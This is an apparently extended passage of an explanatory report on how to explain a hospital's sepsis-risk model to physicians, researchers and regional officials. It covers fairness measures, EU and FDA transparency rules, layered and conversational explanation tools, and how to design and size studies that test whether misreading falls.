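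The official also needs to know how far to trust the 200. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, chance could put the count anywhere from about 175 to 225. A more serious concern is that the model may not be calibrated for this region. If hospitals there give antibiotics by protocol, without the close monitoring that may explain the −6 at the woman's hospital, the estimates for treated patients could be too low. In that case 300 of the 1,000 might deteriorate, well outside the range of 175 to 225. The region can check this only by counting its own outcomes.

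### Errors that differ between groups

Suppose the count comes to 210 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 480 among the rest, close to the expected 200 and 450. A planner might stop there, but a regulator should ask for the same counts by group, as this table does for age. The flagged patients' estimates average 20% in both age groups.

| | Under 75 | 75 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
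| Admissions | 7,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 800 (11%) | 200 (8%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Flagged and deteriorated | 152 (19% of flagged) | 58 (29% of flagged) | 210 (21% of flagged) |
| Not flagged but deteriorated | 248 | 232 | 480 |
| Share of deteriorating patients who had a flag | 38% | 20% | 30% |

Older patients deteriorated more than twice as often as younger ones (11.6% against 5.3%), yet the system flagged a smaller share of them and found one in five of their cases of deterioration.

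Whether this system is "fair" depends on the measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) lists three that people who govern medical AI should be able to interpret. Demographic parity means flagging the same share of each age group, and the system comes fairly close, at 11% and 8%. Equalized odds means the same error rates in each group, and calibration means that a 20% estimate is equally accurate in each. The system meets neither of these last two, but a vendor could truthfully advertise the demographic parity result. When groups deteriorate at different rates, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy all three measures, so a regulator should find out which one the vendor chose and why.

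Tzortzatou Nanopoulou also discusses a care management algorithm that underestimated the health needs of Black patients because it used predicted cost as a measure of need. An accurate explanation of one patient's score could have shown which inputs raised the predicted cost, but not that cost was a poor measure of need. Finding that fault requires comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score are. The review suggests, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that poor understanding among the people in charge contributed to failures like this one.

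### Rankings that look like spending priorities

Across all patients at the woman's hospital, lactate ranked well above antibiotics in the model. Antibiotics could save many lives whatever their rank, but an official with a sepsis budget might conclude from the ranking that faster antibiotics matter little and spend the money elsewhere.

The same mistake is easy to make with real epidemic models. *Coupling wastewater‐based epidemiology with data‐driven machine learning for managing public health risks* (Pagsuyoin, Ng and colleagues, 2025) cites a model in which containment policies were the strongest predictor of COVID-19 cases, followed by the amount of virus in wastewater. This does not prove that the policies worked, though an official might read it that way. Governments tighten rules when infections rise, so a policy could predict cases well even if it did little to prevent them. Virus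 in wastewater likewise predicts infections without causing them, because infected people shed it.

Pagsuyoin and colleagues want to use such models to compare policies, with officials entering hypothetical measures into a trained model to see what it forecasts. This would apply the what-if tool that worried the researchers in Zurich to a whole population. The forecasts would be a sound basis for policy only if the model could separate the effect of a measure from the conditions that led governments to adopt it.

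Officials can also misread the plain counts by taking the 200 expected cases to mean 200 lives saved. Staff may already know about many of these patients, and some will deteriorate despite the review. Staff may also ignore the flags, as the Copenhagen dispatchers mostly did with their alerts. To learn what acting on the flags would change, officials need a comparison between wards that receive them and wards that don't.

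A map of average estimates by hospital would be even riskier. A high average may mean sicker patients rather than worse care. Because "antibiotics given" lowers the estimate, a hospital could also lower its average by prescribing more antibiotics, whether or not its patients did better.

### How officials read forecasts

No published experiment appears to have tested whether officials correctly read explanations of clinical predictions. In *Beyond explainability*, Sona, Sanjith and colleagues (2026) warn that public health officials may take a technical explanation as confirmation that an output is correct. This is plausible, but their article is an opinion piece with no data on how often it happens. The closest evidence is about epidemic forecasts, and most of it is officials and their advisers describing their own experience.

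In the survey by Christen and colleagues, respondents in every income group received policy briefs and graphs less often than they preferred them, and scientific papers more often. Thirteen of 50 respondents from lower-middle-income countries said they hadn't fully understood the modelling methods, compared with one of 33 from high-income countries. These are self-reports made some years after the event, and they would not include people who misread a forecast without noticing.

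The survey team also analysed 11 interviews, which are more useful for designing explanations. Officials found forecasts most helpful for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to order more tests. A senior official in Iceland said that decision-makers wanted to know whether things would be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same". The official also described the country's daily numbers as a sawtooth because its population is so small. A small hospital's monthly count of missed cases would fluctuate in the same way, so officials should look at a year or more of data. Interviewees also valued having an expert present to answer questions. Interactive dashboards were common but rarely featured in senior meetings.

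*Visual preferences for communicating modelling* (2025) reports that intermediaries who explained COVID-19 models to policymakers tried to correct misreadings by drawing attention away from exact numbers and the height of the peak, and towards the shape of the curve and the best and worst cases. Modellers in the study also wanted readers to distinguish forecasts, which predict what will happen, from scenarios, which show what would happen under stated assumptions. The 200 expected cases are a forecast, while the rows for other thresholds are closer to scenarios.

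*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (2026) describes a misreading caused by the design of a chart. The team wrote 152 weekly reports for Australian governments and health committees, with shaded bands showing the range of likely case numbers. Readers could mistake the edge of a band for a predicted course of the epidemic, so the team drew several individual simulated courses over the bands. The team judged from conversations with readers that this helped, but had no capacity to test it formally.

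Leaving uncertainty out avoids confusion about uncertainty bands but can lead readers to take a single number as certain. Omitting it seems to be the usual practice. *Uncertainty displays in pandemic dashboards* (2026) examined 69 Canadian COVID-19 dashboards and found one that showed uncertainty graphically and one that gave a figure for it.

Some experiments have tested forecast displays, but on readers who were not public officials. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (2022) randomly assigned 1,200 California residents to 16 versions of a forecast, combining eight chart types with two vertical axes, and asked them about risk before and after they saw it. A design like this can show whether a chart makes people more or less worried, but that doesn't establish whether they read it correctly. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations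 of geospatial uncertainty data* (2017) found that the most eye-catching parts of a hurricane forecast map influenced how novices interpreted it. Officials who work with forecasts every week may interpret them better, or may only be more confident.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. *Visualizing epidemiological models for policy* (2026) proposes one, not yet carried out, in which policymakers look at pairs of charts and write down what they learned, as if briefing a colleague. Researchers could then check the text for accuracy.

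### A page for the region's officials

Given what officials say they use, the first page should be a short brief about one decision, with the two tables behind it and someone available to explain them. For the invented region it could read:

> The region must decide whether the system should alert staff when a patient's estimated risk is 12% or more. In a silent test on 10,000 admissions, this threshold flagged 1,000 patients, of whom 210 died or needed intensive care within 48 hours. Another 480 patients died or needed intensive care in that time without being flagged. Reviewing the flagged patients would take about 250 hours. Among the patients who died or needed intensive care, the system flagged 38% of those under 75 but only 20% of those who were older. Nobody has tested whether acting on the flags prevents deaths. The model uses lactate and antibiotics to make its estimates, but this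 does not show which treatments or tests to fund.

The brief answers the official's question about which patients the system serves worse. It also states that nobody knows what would change if the region acted. Whether the system meets the required standards is a separate question that depends on the country.

### What the law requires, and for whom

Article 13 of the European Commission's text of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to come with instructions for deployers, the organisations that use it. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and include information that helps people interpret the output "where applicable". The article doesn't mention calibration or workload, so a vendor might comply without giving the region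 either of its two tables.

The later of the article's two starting dates, 2 August 2028, is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set this date when it amended the act in July. National Law Review includes medical devices among these products, so the date probably applies to the woman's system.

Two provisions could weaken the duty. By August 2027, the Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit Article 13 in those cases. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and vendors may keep selling new copies of the same model. A hospital could therefore buy an old system in 2029 without the Article 13 information. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August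 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but whether this deadline applies to a publicly run hospital's system may depend on whether the hospital counts as a public authority.

Article 77 of the amended act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation about a system "in accessible language" through the authority that supervises the market. This covers documents created or kept under the act, so if nobody has calculated the system's error rates by age, there may be no record of them to provide.

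In the United States, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding, and the explanations it recommends are for health professionals. The explanations should let them tell whether the data represent their own patients, whether the software performs unevenly or hasn't been tested in some groups, and whether any of a patient's inputs are missing. In one example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA would not exempt it from the device rules, partly because the vendor doesn't disclose how the cases were spread across sites, breast density and ethnicity.

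The woman's system would almost certainly be a device too, because the guidance classes software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, along with software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, from January 2025, includes an example model card, which is a short standard summary of a model, and advice on testing usability. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also published joint transparency principles in June 2024, which MedDeviceGuide, a trade site, summarises as covering labelling, user interfaces and public disclosure.

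Neither Article 13 of the EU AI Act nor the FDA's decision support guidance entitles a regional planner to an explanation if the planner neither runs the hospitals nor regulates the software. The region can still require an explanation as a condition of purchase. The contract should allow a silent test on local patients and require the vendor to supply whatever the region needs to count errors by patient group.

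## Serving several groups from one system

The woman's 20% now has three explanations: a screen for her physician, a page for researchers and a brief for the region's officials. One system can hold all three, but it has to get the right one to each reader. The hospital can assign a version to each role, show everyone a short explanation with more detail on request, or let readers ask questions in a conversation.

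### Fixed versions by role

Hospital software can pick a template for the reader's role based on their login, then fill in the patient's figures. *DiagnoLLM* (2025) describes a system of this kind for Alzheimer's disease. A neural network computes the probability of disease, and an attribution method finds the five inputs that influenced it most. A language model then uses these results, and each input's value and reference range, to write a technical report for clinicians and a plain-language one for patients.

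Roles make some difference. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, nurses and physicians disagreed about how important explanations are, and the gap widened after they saw some. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because physicians do more of the diagnosing and treatment planning.

The main drawback of serving several groups from one system is upkeep. If the developers retrain the woman's model, someone has to check the eight rows on the physician's screen, the eleven on the researcher's page and every figure in the official's brief.

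A fixed version fails when the system guesses wrongly about the reader. For example, a physician who also does research may be on a night shift while the software still shows the researcher's page. One row gives the output as 40% with antibiotics "not given", which the physician could misread as a reason to continue the drug.

Collecting more personal details about users might not improve the guess about which explanation they need. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked 149 people to check a system that flags toxic internet comments and highlights the words behind each decision. The researchers recorded each person's age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness to experience were related to how well people actually understood the explanations. The participants were recruited online for a task that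 needs no training, so the result doesn't show that a physician and a statistician need the same chart, but it suggests that a hospital would gain little from profiling its physicians.

Versions can also appear to contradict each other. Suppose the ward compares the woman with all patients, while intensive care, where high lactate is common, compares her with patients who have high lactate. The ward's chart gives lactate +16, and the intensive care chart gives it 0. Both are correct, but when the ward physician phones to discuss a transfer, the two physicians may spend the call arguing about whether her lactate matters.

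To prevent this, the system should calculate each result once, store it with its method and comparison group, and build every version from the stored results. Versions can then differ in wording and detail. If a group needs a different comparison, its screen should show next to the figures that the comparison differs.

### Layers that open on request

If explanations are layered, the system doesn't have to identify the reader. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) presents a mock-up for software that recommends ventilator settings. The first level shows the recommendation, the system's certainty, and a warning about any unusual input value. A button opens a second level with the available inputs, their importance, and a simple rule that approximates the model.

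Four physicians and four nurses at a German university hospital tried the mock-up in separate groups. Both groups liked the first level. The physicians also found the second useful, but the nurses thought it was too detailed and said interested colleagues could open it. When shown three versions of the input list, the physicians chose the fullest, which included values and times, and the nurses chose the shortest.

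Familiarity could account for some of this gap between the professions, because the physicians had helped with earlier stages of the project and the nurses had never seen it. Either way, the layers suited both groups, which is their advantage over fixed versions. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists in explainable AI also favoured layers for health apps in Bangladesh, with summaries for general users and more detail for clinicians and developers, though nobody tested the idea.

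The physicians in Germany rejected one item in the second level, the simple rule. Three of the four found it easy to understand (the fourth gave no answer), but all four considered it unsuitable for clinical work. They feared that it would make the model look simpler than it is and that inexperienced staff would learn unproven medical rules from it. An extra layer can therefore add a misreading, even if readers have to click to see it.

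Layers take little work to build, since everyone gets the same content, but readers must work out which layer answers their question. Xuan and colleagues observed this problem in interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. Each person read three explanations of a credit decision: SHAP bars, a counterfactual, and a set of curves, each showing how one applicant's score would change if a single input varied and the rest stayed fixed. All nine judged the inputs' importance from the shape of the curves, which don't show importance.

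The interviewers then put all three explanations on one screen, so participants could see the right answer. Many kept relying on the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. One participant had ranked the inputs from the curves, saw that the bars appeared to give the same ranking, and took this as proof that the curves show importance.

### Conversation

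In a conversational interface, the reader types a question and the software selects the type of explanation to give, so the reader doesn't have to know that "What would need to change?" calls for a counterfactual.

Conversation takes time, though, whereas an explanation shown beside an estimate may take almost none. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), sonographers estimating the age of a fetus from scans took 17.2 seconds per image before explanations were added and 19.6 seconds afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people each made ten decisions about loans. The average session lasted 22 minutes without explanations, 34 with a dashboard, 52 with a menu-based chat and 62 with a chat run by a language model. Compared with no explanation, the language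 model chat added about four minutes per decision, and the woman's physician may have no more time than that.

The participants in that experiment gained little from the extra time. Those who used the language model were less likely than dashboard users to name the inputs that SHAP ranked highest. This is a crude measure of understanding, because they were naming the inputs behind their own decisions. The evidence of over-reliance is clearer. When their first decision was right and the system's advice was wrong, participants kept their own decision an average of 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the language model. The experiment used GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, but a more fluent model could well be more persuasive.

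A written list of questions and answers may work as well as a chat. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people charts of a deliberately flawed model that predicts bike rentals. Half could also question a language model, and the other half had fixed answers to common questions from a pretest. In a later test without either aid, the chat group answered 50% of questions about the model correctly, and the list group 47%. The chat group located the model's errors in 34% of cases, and the list group in 31%. The experiment was small, participants made only modest use of the help, and there was no comparison group without help. Still, a hospital should try a good list first, since its staff can check every answer in advance.

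A chatbot can also leave a misreading uncorrected. After using the dashboard, the nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed used a chatbot that ran a suitable method for each question. One participant was studying the bars for a single applicant when the chatbot displayed the importance of inputs across all applicants. The two rankings differed, which the participant called "very confusing". Both were correct, but the chatbot hadn't explained that they measured different things.

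### The Explanation Navigator

Xuan and colleagues concluded that readers need to see an explanation that can answer their question and learn why the one in front of them can't. Similarly, research on misconceptions has found that people revise a false belief more readily when a text identifies the error, explains it and offers an alternative. In September 2026, Xuan and colleagues presented the Explanation Navigator, which does this in four steps. For example, the woman's physician might look at her bars and ask what the estimate would be without antibiotics.

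1. **Detect the question.** A language model works out what the physician wants to know, which here is how the output would respond to one changed entry.
2. **Check the displayed explanation.** The language model compares the question with notes that the developers have written about the bar chart. The notes cover its purpose, how the software calculates it and which conclusions it doesn't support. The bars divide up the difference between 10% and 20%, so they can't answer this question.
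3. **State the limit.** The reply explains that the −6 is an average of two comparisons, so adding six points back doesn't give the estimate without antibiotics.
4. **Supply an explanation that can answer.** Ordinary code runs the prediction model again with antibiotics "not given". The reply reports the result, 40%, and explains why this calculation fits the question.

If the chart's bars contain the answer to the question, the system answers directly and skips the last two steps. Otherwise it states only the limit that matters for this question instead of a long list of warnings. The original chart stays on the screen so the reader can compare the two explanations.

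On a ward, the fourth step could create a new misreading. A physician who sees the estimate rise from 20% to 40% may conclude that antibiotics have halved the woman's risk. The developers' notes on that calculation therefore need their own warning that it doesn't show a treatment effect. If the physician asks whether to continue the antibiotics, the reply would have to refer them to the sepsis protocol, as the physician's screen does.

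### The trial of 316 people

Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people and a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Each participant saw either SHAP bars or the curves. A third got only the explanation and a short note on what it conveys. Another third could chat with a version of the system that stopped after stating the limit, and the rest chatted with the full system. Participants in both chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

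Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without using the chat. Six questions were out of scope, and the right answer to these was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits stated | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope questions, SHAP bars | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Out-of-scope questions, curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
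| In-scope questions, SHAP bars | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

After the chat, participants were better at telling in-scope questions from out-of-scope ones. Their accuracy rose on both kinds, which wouldn't have happened if they had only learned to answer "cannot tell" more often, because that answer was wrong for every in-scope question. Extra time could plausibly explain part of the result, since people with only the explanation finished in about 10 minutes and the others took about 16. But the two chat groups took almost equally long, so time can't explain why the full system did so much better than stating limits alone.

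Xuan and colleagues suggest that an explanation that answers the question makes the limits of the original one clearer by contrast. Another possible reason is that people dislike being left without an answer. For the SHAP bars, participants who only learned the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than participants who had no chat, though both groups saw the same bars. The ratings recovered with the full system.

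Even with the full system, people misjudged more than a third of the out-of-scope questions. The test also came straight after the chat, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts until a physician's next shift.

Applying the result to a hospital requires more caution because the participants were mainly non-technical and the decisions were about credit. Physicians' medical knowledge could help them notice a wrong inference or make it more tempting. The system also adapted to people's questions, not their professions, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians, researchers and officials need different replies to the same question.

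### An assistant and a dashboard in health care

A comparison from October 2026 is closer to clinical practice but much smaller. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) recruited ten people with health backgrounds, including students and a radiotherapist. They analysed only five, excluding the others because their questionnaires showed signs that they had used AI improperly or otherwise taken part dishonestly to get a gift card.

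Each of the five participants used a conversational assistant and a dashboard to study a model that predicts heart disease. Both tools offered the same SHAP values, counterfactuals and what-if calculations. Results differed most clearly when participants had to name the input that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with the assistant, but with the dashboard all five named the input that ranked highest across all patients. Two of them said they weren't sure which ranking the question meant.

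The assistant displayed the patient's own ranking directly, so participants could copy the answer, and its advantage here doesn't show that they understood better. The dashboard showed the rankings for one patient and for all patients side by side, and people had to choose between them. A designer could fix much of this problem without adding a chat, by having the dashboard open on the patient's ranking and labelling the other "all patients".

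The assistant caused a different error. When asked to describe the prediction model, one participant described Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat, instead of the small decision tree that made the predictions. Someone who confuses the two may trust a poor prediction because the chat is articulate, or dismiss a good one after the chat makes a mistake. The screen should show the prediction model's name and accuracy throughout the conversation.

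Participants typically rated the assistant two points higher out of five than the other tool for ease of use, clarity and their own sense of understanding. They trusted the two tools about equally, and the participant with the most clinical experience gave both the same rating on every measure. All three interviewees wanted a combination of the two. Five people are too few to settle which tool is better, and Barbu and colleagues present the study as a guide for their next prototype.

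### Why the language model should only word the results

A language model that writes explanations from scratch can give the physician one list of reasons and the researcher another, and neither list is guaranteed to match the calculation. If code computes the results first, both readers get the same figures, such as +16 and −6, and anyone can check the text against them. Software can also block a reply that contains a figure missing from the stored results.

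Clinicians notice when this discipline is missing. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics liked that a language model's recommendations saved time, but criticised them as too general and sometimes made up. *DiagnoLLM* grounds its reports in computed results, but also prompts its language model to recommend next steps. In the woman's case, a model with the same instructions could easily turn the −6 into advice to continue the antibiotics.

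Barbu and colleagues go further and never give the language model the results. The model reads the question, chooses which calculations to run and writes a sentence describing what it will do. The hospital's own software then runs the calculations and puts the figures into fixed templates. This way, the language model can't alter the results, and patients' records don't go to an outside company. The answers are stiffer, though. One participant complained of getting a ranked table when asking for the single most important factor.

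The language model can still choose the wrong calculation. Barbu and colleagues tested six models on 343 requests, some of which called for no calculation at all. The best model responded correctly to 89.8% of them, and the one in the user study to 86.9%. The model in the user study responded correctly to only 2 of the 15 requests that conflicted with the earlier conversation. When a request didn't specify a patient, two other models sometimes picked one without telling the user. Some models also answered questions about treatment by explaining the patient's prediction, which encourages the misreading that the woman's screen warns against.

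A ward system can prevent the mix-up between patients by identifying the patient from the open record rather than through the language model. Treatment questions are harder to control, because physicians can phrase them in many ways. Correct figures don't prevent over-reliance. In the loan experiment, software computed the explanations and the language model only elaborated on them, yet people who used it were the least likely to keep their own decision when it was correct.

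### An arrangement for the woman's hospital

The hospital can combine methods. The login can set the opening version, with a visible button for the others, so that a reader who gets the wrong version can switch with one click. The warning about antibiotics stays on the physician's first layer. The second layer can hold fixed answers to common questions, such as what the estimate would be without antibiotics and why that figure isn't a treatment effect.

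A chat like the Explanation Navigator is better suited to researchers and officials, who have time for it. Participants in the credit trial spent about seven minutes with the full system, and physicians could spend that long with it in a training session before they use the chart on the ward. The hospital should keep a log of the questions people ask. If many physicians ask whether the −6 means that the drug is working, the warning on the first layer isn't preventing that misreading and the designers should rewrite it.

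## Testing whether misreading falls

A log of questions includes only readers who have doubts. A physician who is sure that the −6 shows the antibiotics working has no reason to ask. Someone has to give physicians questions with known answers to learn how many of them believe this and whether a new screen reduces that number.

### Questions with known answers

Xuan and colleagues recommend that evaluations include questions the explanation can't answer, each with a "cannot tell from this explanation" option. Testing only what the explanation shows isn't enough, because in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, participants who did well on what the explanations stated were not clearly better than the others at noticing what was missing. Evaluations therefore have to score these two abilities separately.

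Each wrong answer can be written to match one misreading, so that the results show which errors people make. For the woman's bar chart, the questions could be:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Did "antibiotics given" raise or lower the estimate? | Lowered it | "Raised it" (misses the direction of the bar) |
| Would stopping the antibiotics raise her risk? | Cannot tell | "Yes" (takes the share for a treatment effect) |
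| What would the estimate be if the entry were "not given"? | Cannot tell | "26%" (adds the six points back) |
| Is lactate the most important entry for most patients? | Cannot tell | "Yes" (generalises from one patient) |
| What was her own risk before she fell ill? | Cannot tell | "10%" (takes the average for her earlier risk) |

The in-scope question shows whether someone answers "cannot tell" every time. That answer is wrong for this question, but it is a failure to read the chart rather than a misreading.

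Physicians may answer the treatment question from medical knowledge, even if the question begins "From this chart alone". A second invented patient, whose chart adds five points for "antibiotics given", helps to show which physicians are doing this. A physician who reads the bars as treatment effects will say that stopping the drug would help this patient, while one who relies on medical knowledge will probably say that stopping it would harm both patients.

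The correct answer can also depend on the version. The researcher's page gives the estimate with antibiotics "not given" and the average shares across all patients, so readers can answer the third and fourth questions from it. Only questions with the same correct answer in both versions allow a fair comparison. The treatment question does, because neither version contains the information needed to answer it.

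After each answer, participants should state their confidence from 0 to 100, as they did in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. If a quarter of physicians misread each of two screens, the screen whose misreaders are 90% confident on average is less safe than the one whose misreaders are 50% confident. That study also presented each explanation as coming from a different model for a different disease, so that participants couldn't carry information over. It went through several pilot rounds, and a hospital can use think-aloud sessions as its pilot.

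The test should include some cases where following the system is a mistake. If every recommendation is sound, physicians do best by agreeing, whether or not they can read the chart. One patient's outcome can't prove an estimate of 20% wrong, because one in five patients with that estimate should deteriorate. A safer way to construct these cases is to plant an error that participants could find, such as a lactate of 4.0 on the screen when the laboratory report lists 1.4. The chart still correctly describes what the model did with the 4.0. A physician who reads the chart correctly but follows the estimate anyway is over-relying on the system, while one who misreads it may be following the estimate because of the misreading.

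Participants should make their decisions first, then answer the reading questions, rate the explanation, and only then learn how they did. If the reading questions came first, their "cannot tell" option could alert participants that something is missing and so improve their decisions.

A test straight after training may only show what people remember for an hour. The same participants should return after, say, four weeks and read charts for new patients. They should have the chart in front of them, as they would on the ward, because working from memory is a different ability. *Incremental XAI* (2024) measured how well people could estimate a model's output with and without the explanation in view. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025) separates two parts of memory: which inputs people can name, and whether they know which way each one moved the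 estimate. A physician might remember that the model uses lactate and antibiotics but forget that antibiotics lowered the woman's estimate.

### Satisfaction, trust, agreement and decisions

Evaluations often measure something other than reading. Four common measures can all improve while more people misread the chart:

| Measure | How it can rise while reading gets worse |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | New wording makes the −6 sound like a benefit of treatment, which physicians find more useful |
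| Trust in the system | Physicians believe the model has detected that the drug is working |
| Agreement with the system | Physicians find the −6 reassuring and accept a recommendation of routine observation |
| Decision quality | Misled physicians follow the advice more often, and the advice is usually right |

The last row may seem surprising. Suppose physicians alone make the right decision in 80 of 100 cases, and the system's advice is right in 90. Even if they all misread the screen, they will make 90 right decisions if it persuades them to follow every recommendation, including the ten wrong ones.

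There is good evidence that satisfaction is a poor substitute for understanding. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people in the United States to choose when hypothetical people should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each practice decision, one group received a useful explanation, such as that a long lifespan favours claiming later. A second group received an empty explanation, restating that the best age gave the best result, and a third received none.

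In a later test without help, the choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. The first two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations. Satisfaction with the practice session depended more on how well people had done in the test than on which explanations they got. Participants had seen their errors before they gave these ratings, which is a good reason to collect ratings before any feedback. An empty explanation would also be a useful control on the ward, because it shows how much of an effect comes from having any text on the screen.

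People's ratings of their own understanding are not much better. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. A highlight marked the part of each curve that the AI had supposedly used, and the researchers varied how much of the highlight was in the right place. When 55% of it was, participants predicted 52.5% of the classifications correctly, little better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

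Asking people to predict a model's output is a more objective test, but it can't replace direct questions either. When the highlights were entirely correct, 23 people correctly predicted at least 80% of the classifications, but only 12 of them could describe the rule the AI followed. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words.

Confidence in a decision can also rise without any gain in accuracy. This happened in the case reviews by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, where the odds of a higher confidence rating were 58% higher with conditional Shapley values than with no explanation. And people can get better at reading an explanation without noticing. In the credit trial, the full Explanation Navigator helped people read the SHAP bars, but Xuan and colleagues found no significant change in how easy people thought the bars were to understand.

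A hospital should measure decision quality because it matters most to patients, even though it is a poor guide to misreading. Measuring it may take a far larger study. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), which describes software for running such experiments, calculates that detecting the differences in decision accuracy seen in its own results would take 154 people for one dataset and 22,395 for another.

### Giving each version to each group

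Suppose the hospital gives physicians the clinical version and researchers the technical one, and finds that 25% of the physicians and 20% of the researchers misread the treatment question. This doesn't show that adapting the explanation helped, because the physicians might have done equally well with the technical version. Testing both versions on physicians alone isn't enough either, because if they do better with the clinical one, it may be better for everyone.

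To test adaptation, the hospital has to give each version to half of each group, chosen at random. Both versions need the same warning about antibiotics, or the experiment may only measure the effect of the warning. Invented results could look like this:

| Share who misread | Technical version | Clinical version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Researchers | 20% | 30% | +10 points |

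The clinical version helps physicians and harms researchers, who may be guessing at the details it leaves out. The difference between the two changes is called the interaction:

$$(40-25)-(20-30)=25\text{ points}$$

If the groups are equally large, 30% of readers misread when everyone gets the technical version, and 27.5% when everyone gets the clinical one. Matching the version to the group lowers the rate to 22.5%. This is only five percentage points better than giving everyone the clinical version, a much smaller difference than the interaction. The hospital has to weigh that gain against the work of maintaining two versions.

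How many people would the experiment need? If each person answers one question, the number in each of the four cells of the table is:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\,\sum p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.24+0.1875+0.16+0.21)}{0.25^2}\approx 100.2$$

Here $p$ is the share who misread in a cell and $\Delta$ is the interaction. The 1.96 is for a two-sided 5% test, which would give a false positive in 5% of studies if no interaction existed. The 0.842 is for 80% power, so four in five studies would detect the interaction if the invented rates were true. Rounding up gives 101 people per cell, or 404 in all. If a quarter of them are likely to miss the test four weeks later, the hospital would need to start with 135 per cell, or 540 in all.

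A significant interaction doesn't prove that each group does best with its own version. With 101 people per cell, the chance of separately detecting the physicians' improvement is about 64%, and the chance of separately detecting the researchers' deterioration is 38%. Detecting each with 80% power would take about 150 physicians and 290 researchers per version, or 880 people altogether.

Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because someone who misreads one chart is likely to misread the next. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, testing the interaction with six questions each would take about 42 people per cell, or 168 in total. The analysis then has to account for repeated answers from the same person. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues needed fewer participants because each person reviewed cases with several versions.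 This is risky in a test of misreading, because a physician who has learned something from the clinical version will still know it when reading the technical one.

Now suppose the clinical version helps both groups. Misreading falls from 40% to 25% among physicians, as before, and from 20% to 15% among researchers. The hospital should then give everyone the clinical version, because 20% would misread it, compared with 22.5% if the hospital matched versions to groups. This result supports simplifying explanations for everyone rather than adapting them to each group. Physicians still benefit more than researchers, an interaction of ten points, but detecting it would take about 2,250 people and wouldn't change the decision.

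An interaction of this kind can depend on whether the change is measured in odds or percentage points. Halving the odds of misreading in both groups lowers the rate by 15 points among physicians, from 40% to 25%, but by nine points among researchers, from 20% to 11%. A reversal, as in the first example, appears on both scales.

Most interactions are harder to detect than the 25-point interaction in that example. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a statistics blog post, describes a more typical case in which a treatment helps two equal-sized groups and the interaction is half as large as the average effect. The estimate of the interaction is also twice as uncertain as that of the average effect, so detecting the interaction takes 16 times as many people. A study with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect this interaction. When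 such a study detects the interaction, it overstates the size more than threefold on average.

If the hospital wants to give everyone one version, it also needs to know that it doesn't harm either group. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small study can easily miss a real one. Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a loss of ten points would matter, then tested whether their data ruled out a loss that large. For their two best sets of highlights, the data neither showed a loss nor ruled one out. On the ward, if researchers misread each version 20% of the time, ruling out a ten-point rise would take about 200 researchers per version, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test.

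People can be randomly assigned a version to read, but not a profession. Physicians and researchers also differ in age, statistical training and experience with charts, so an interaction between version and profession doesn't show which of these differences matters. It helps to record them, and to randomly assign the physician's or researcher's task to people who do both jobs. Adding officials and their brief would create nine cells. At about 100 people per cell, the study would need 900 participants, including 300 officials, more than most regions could recruit.

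### What small studies can detect

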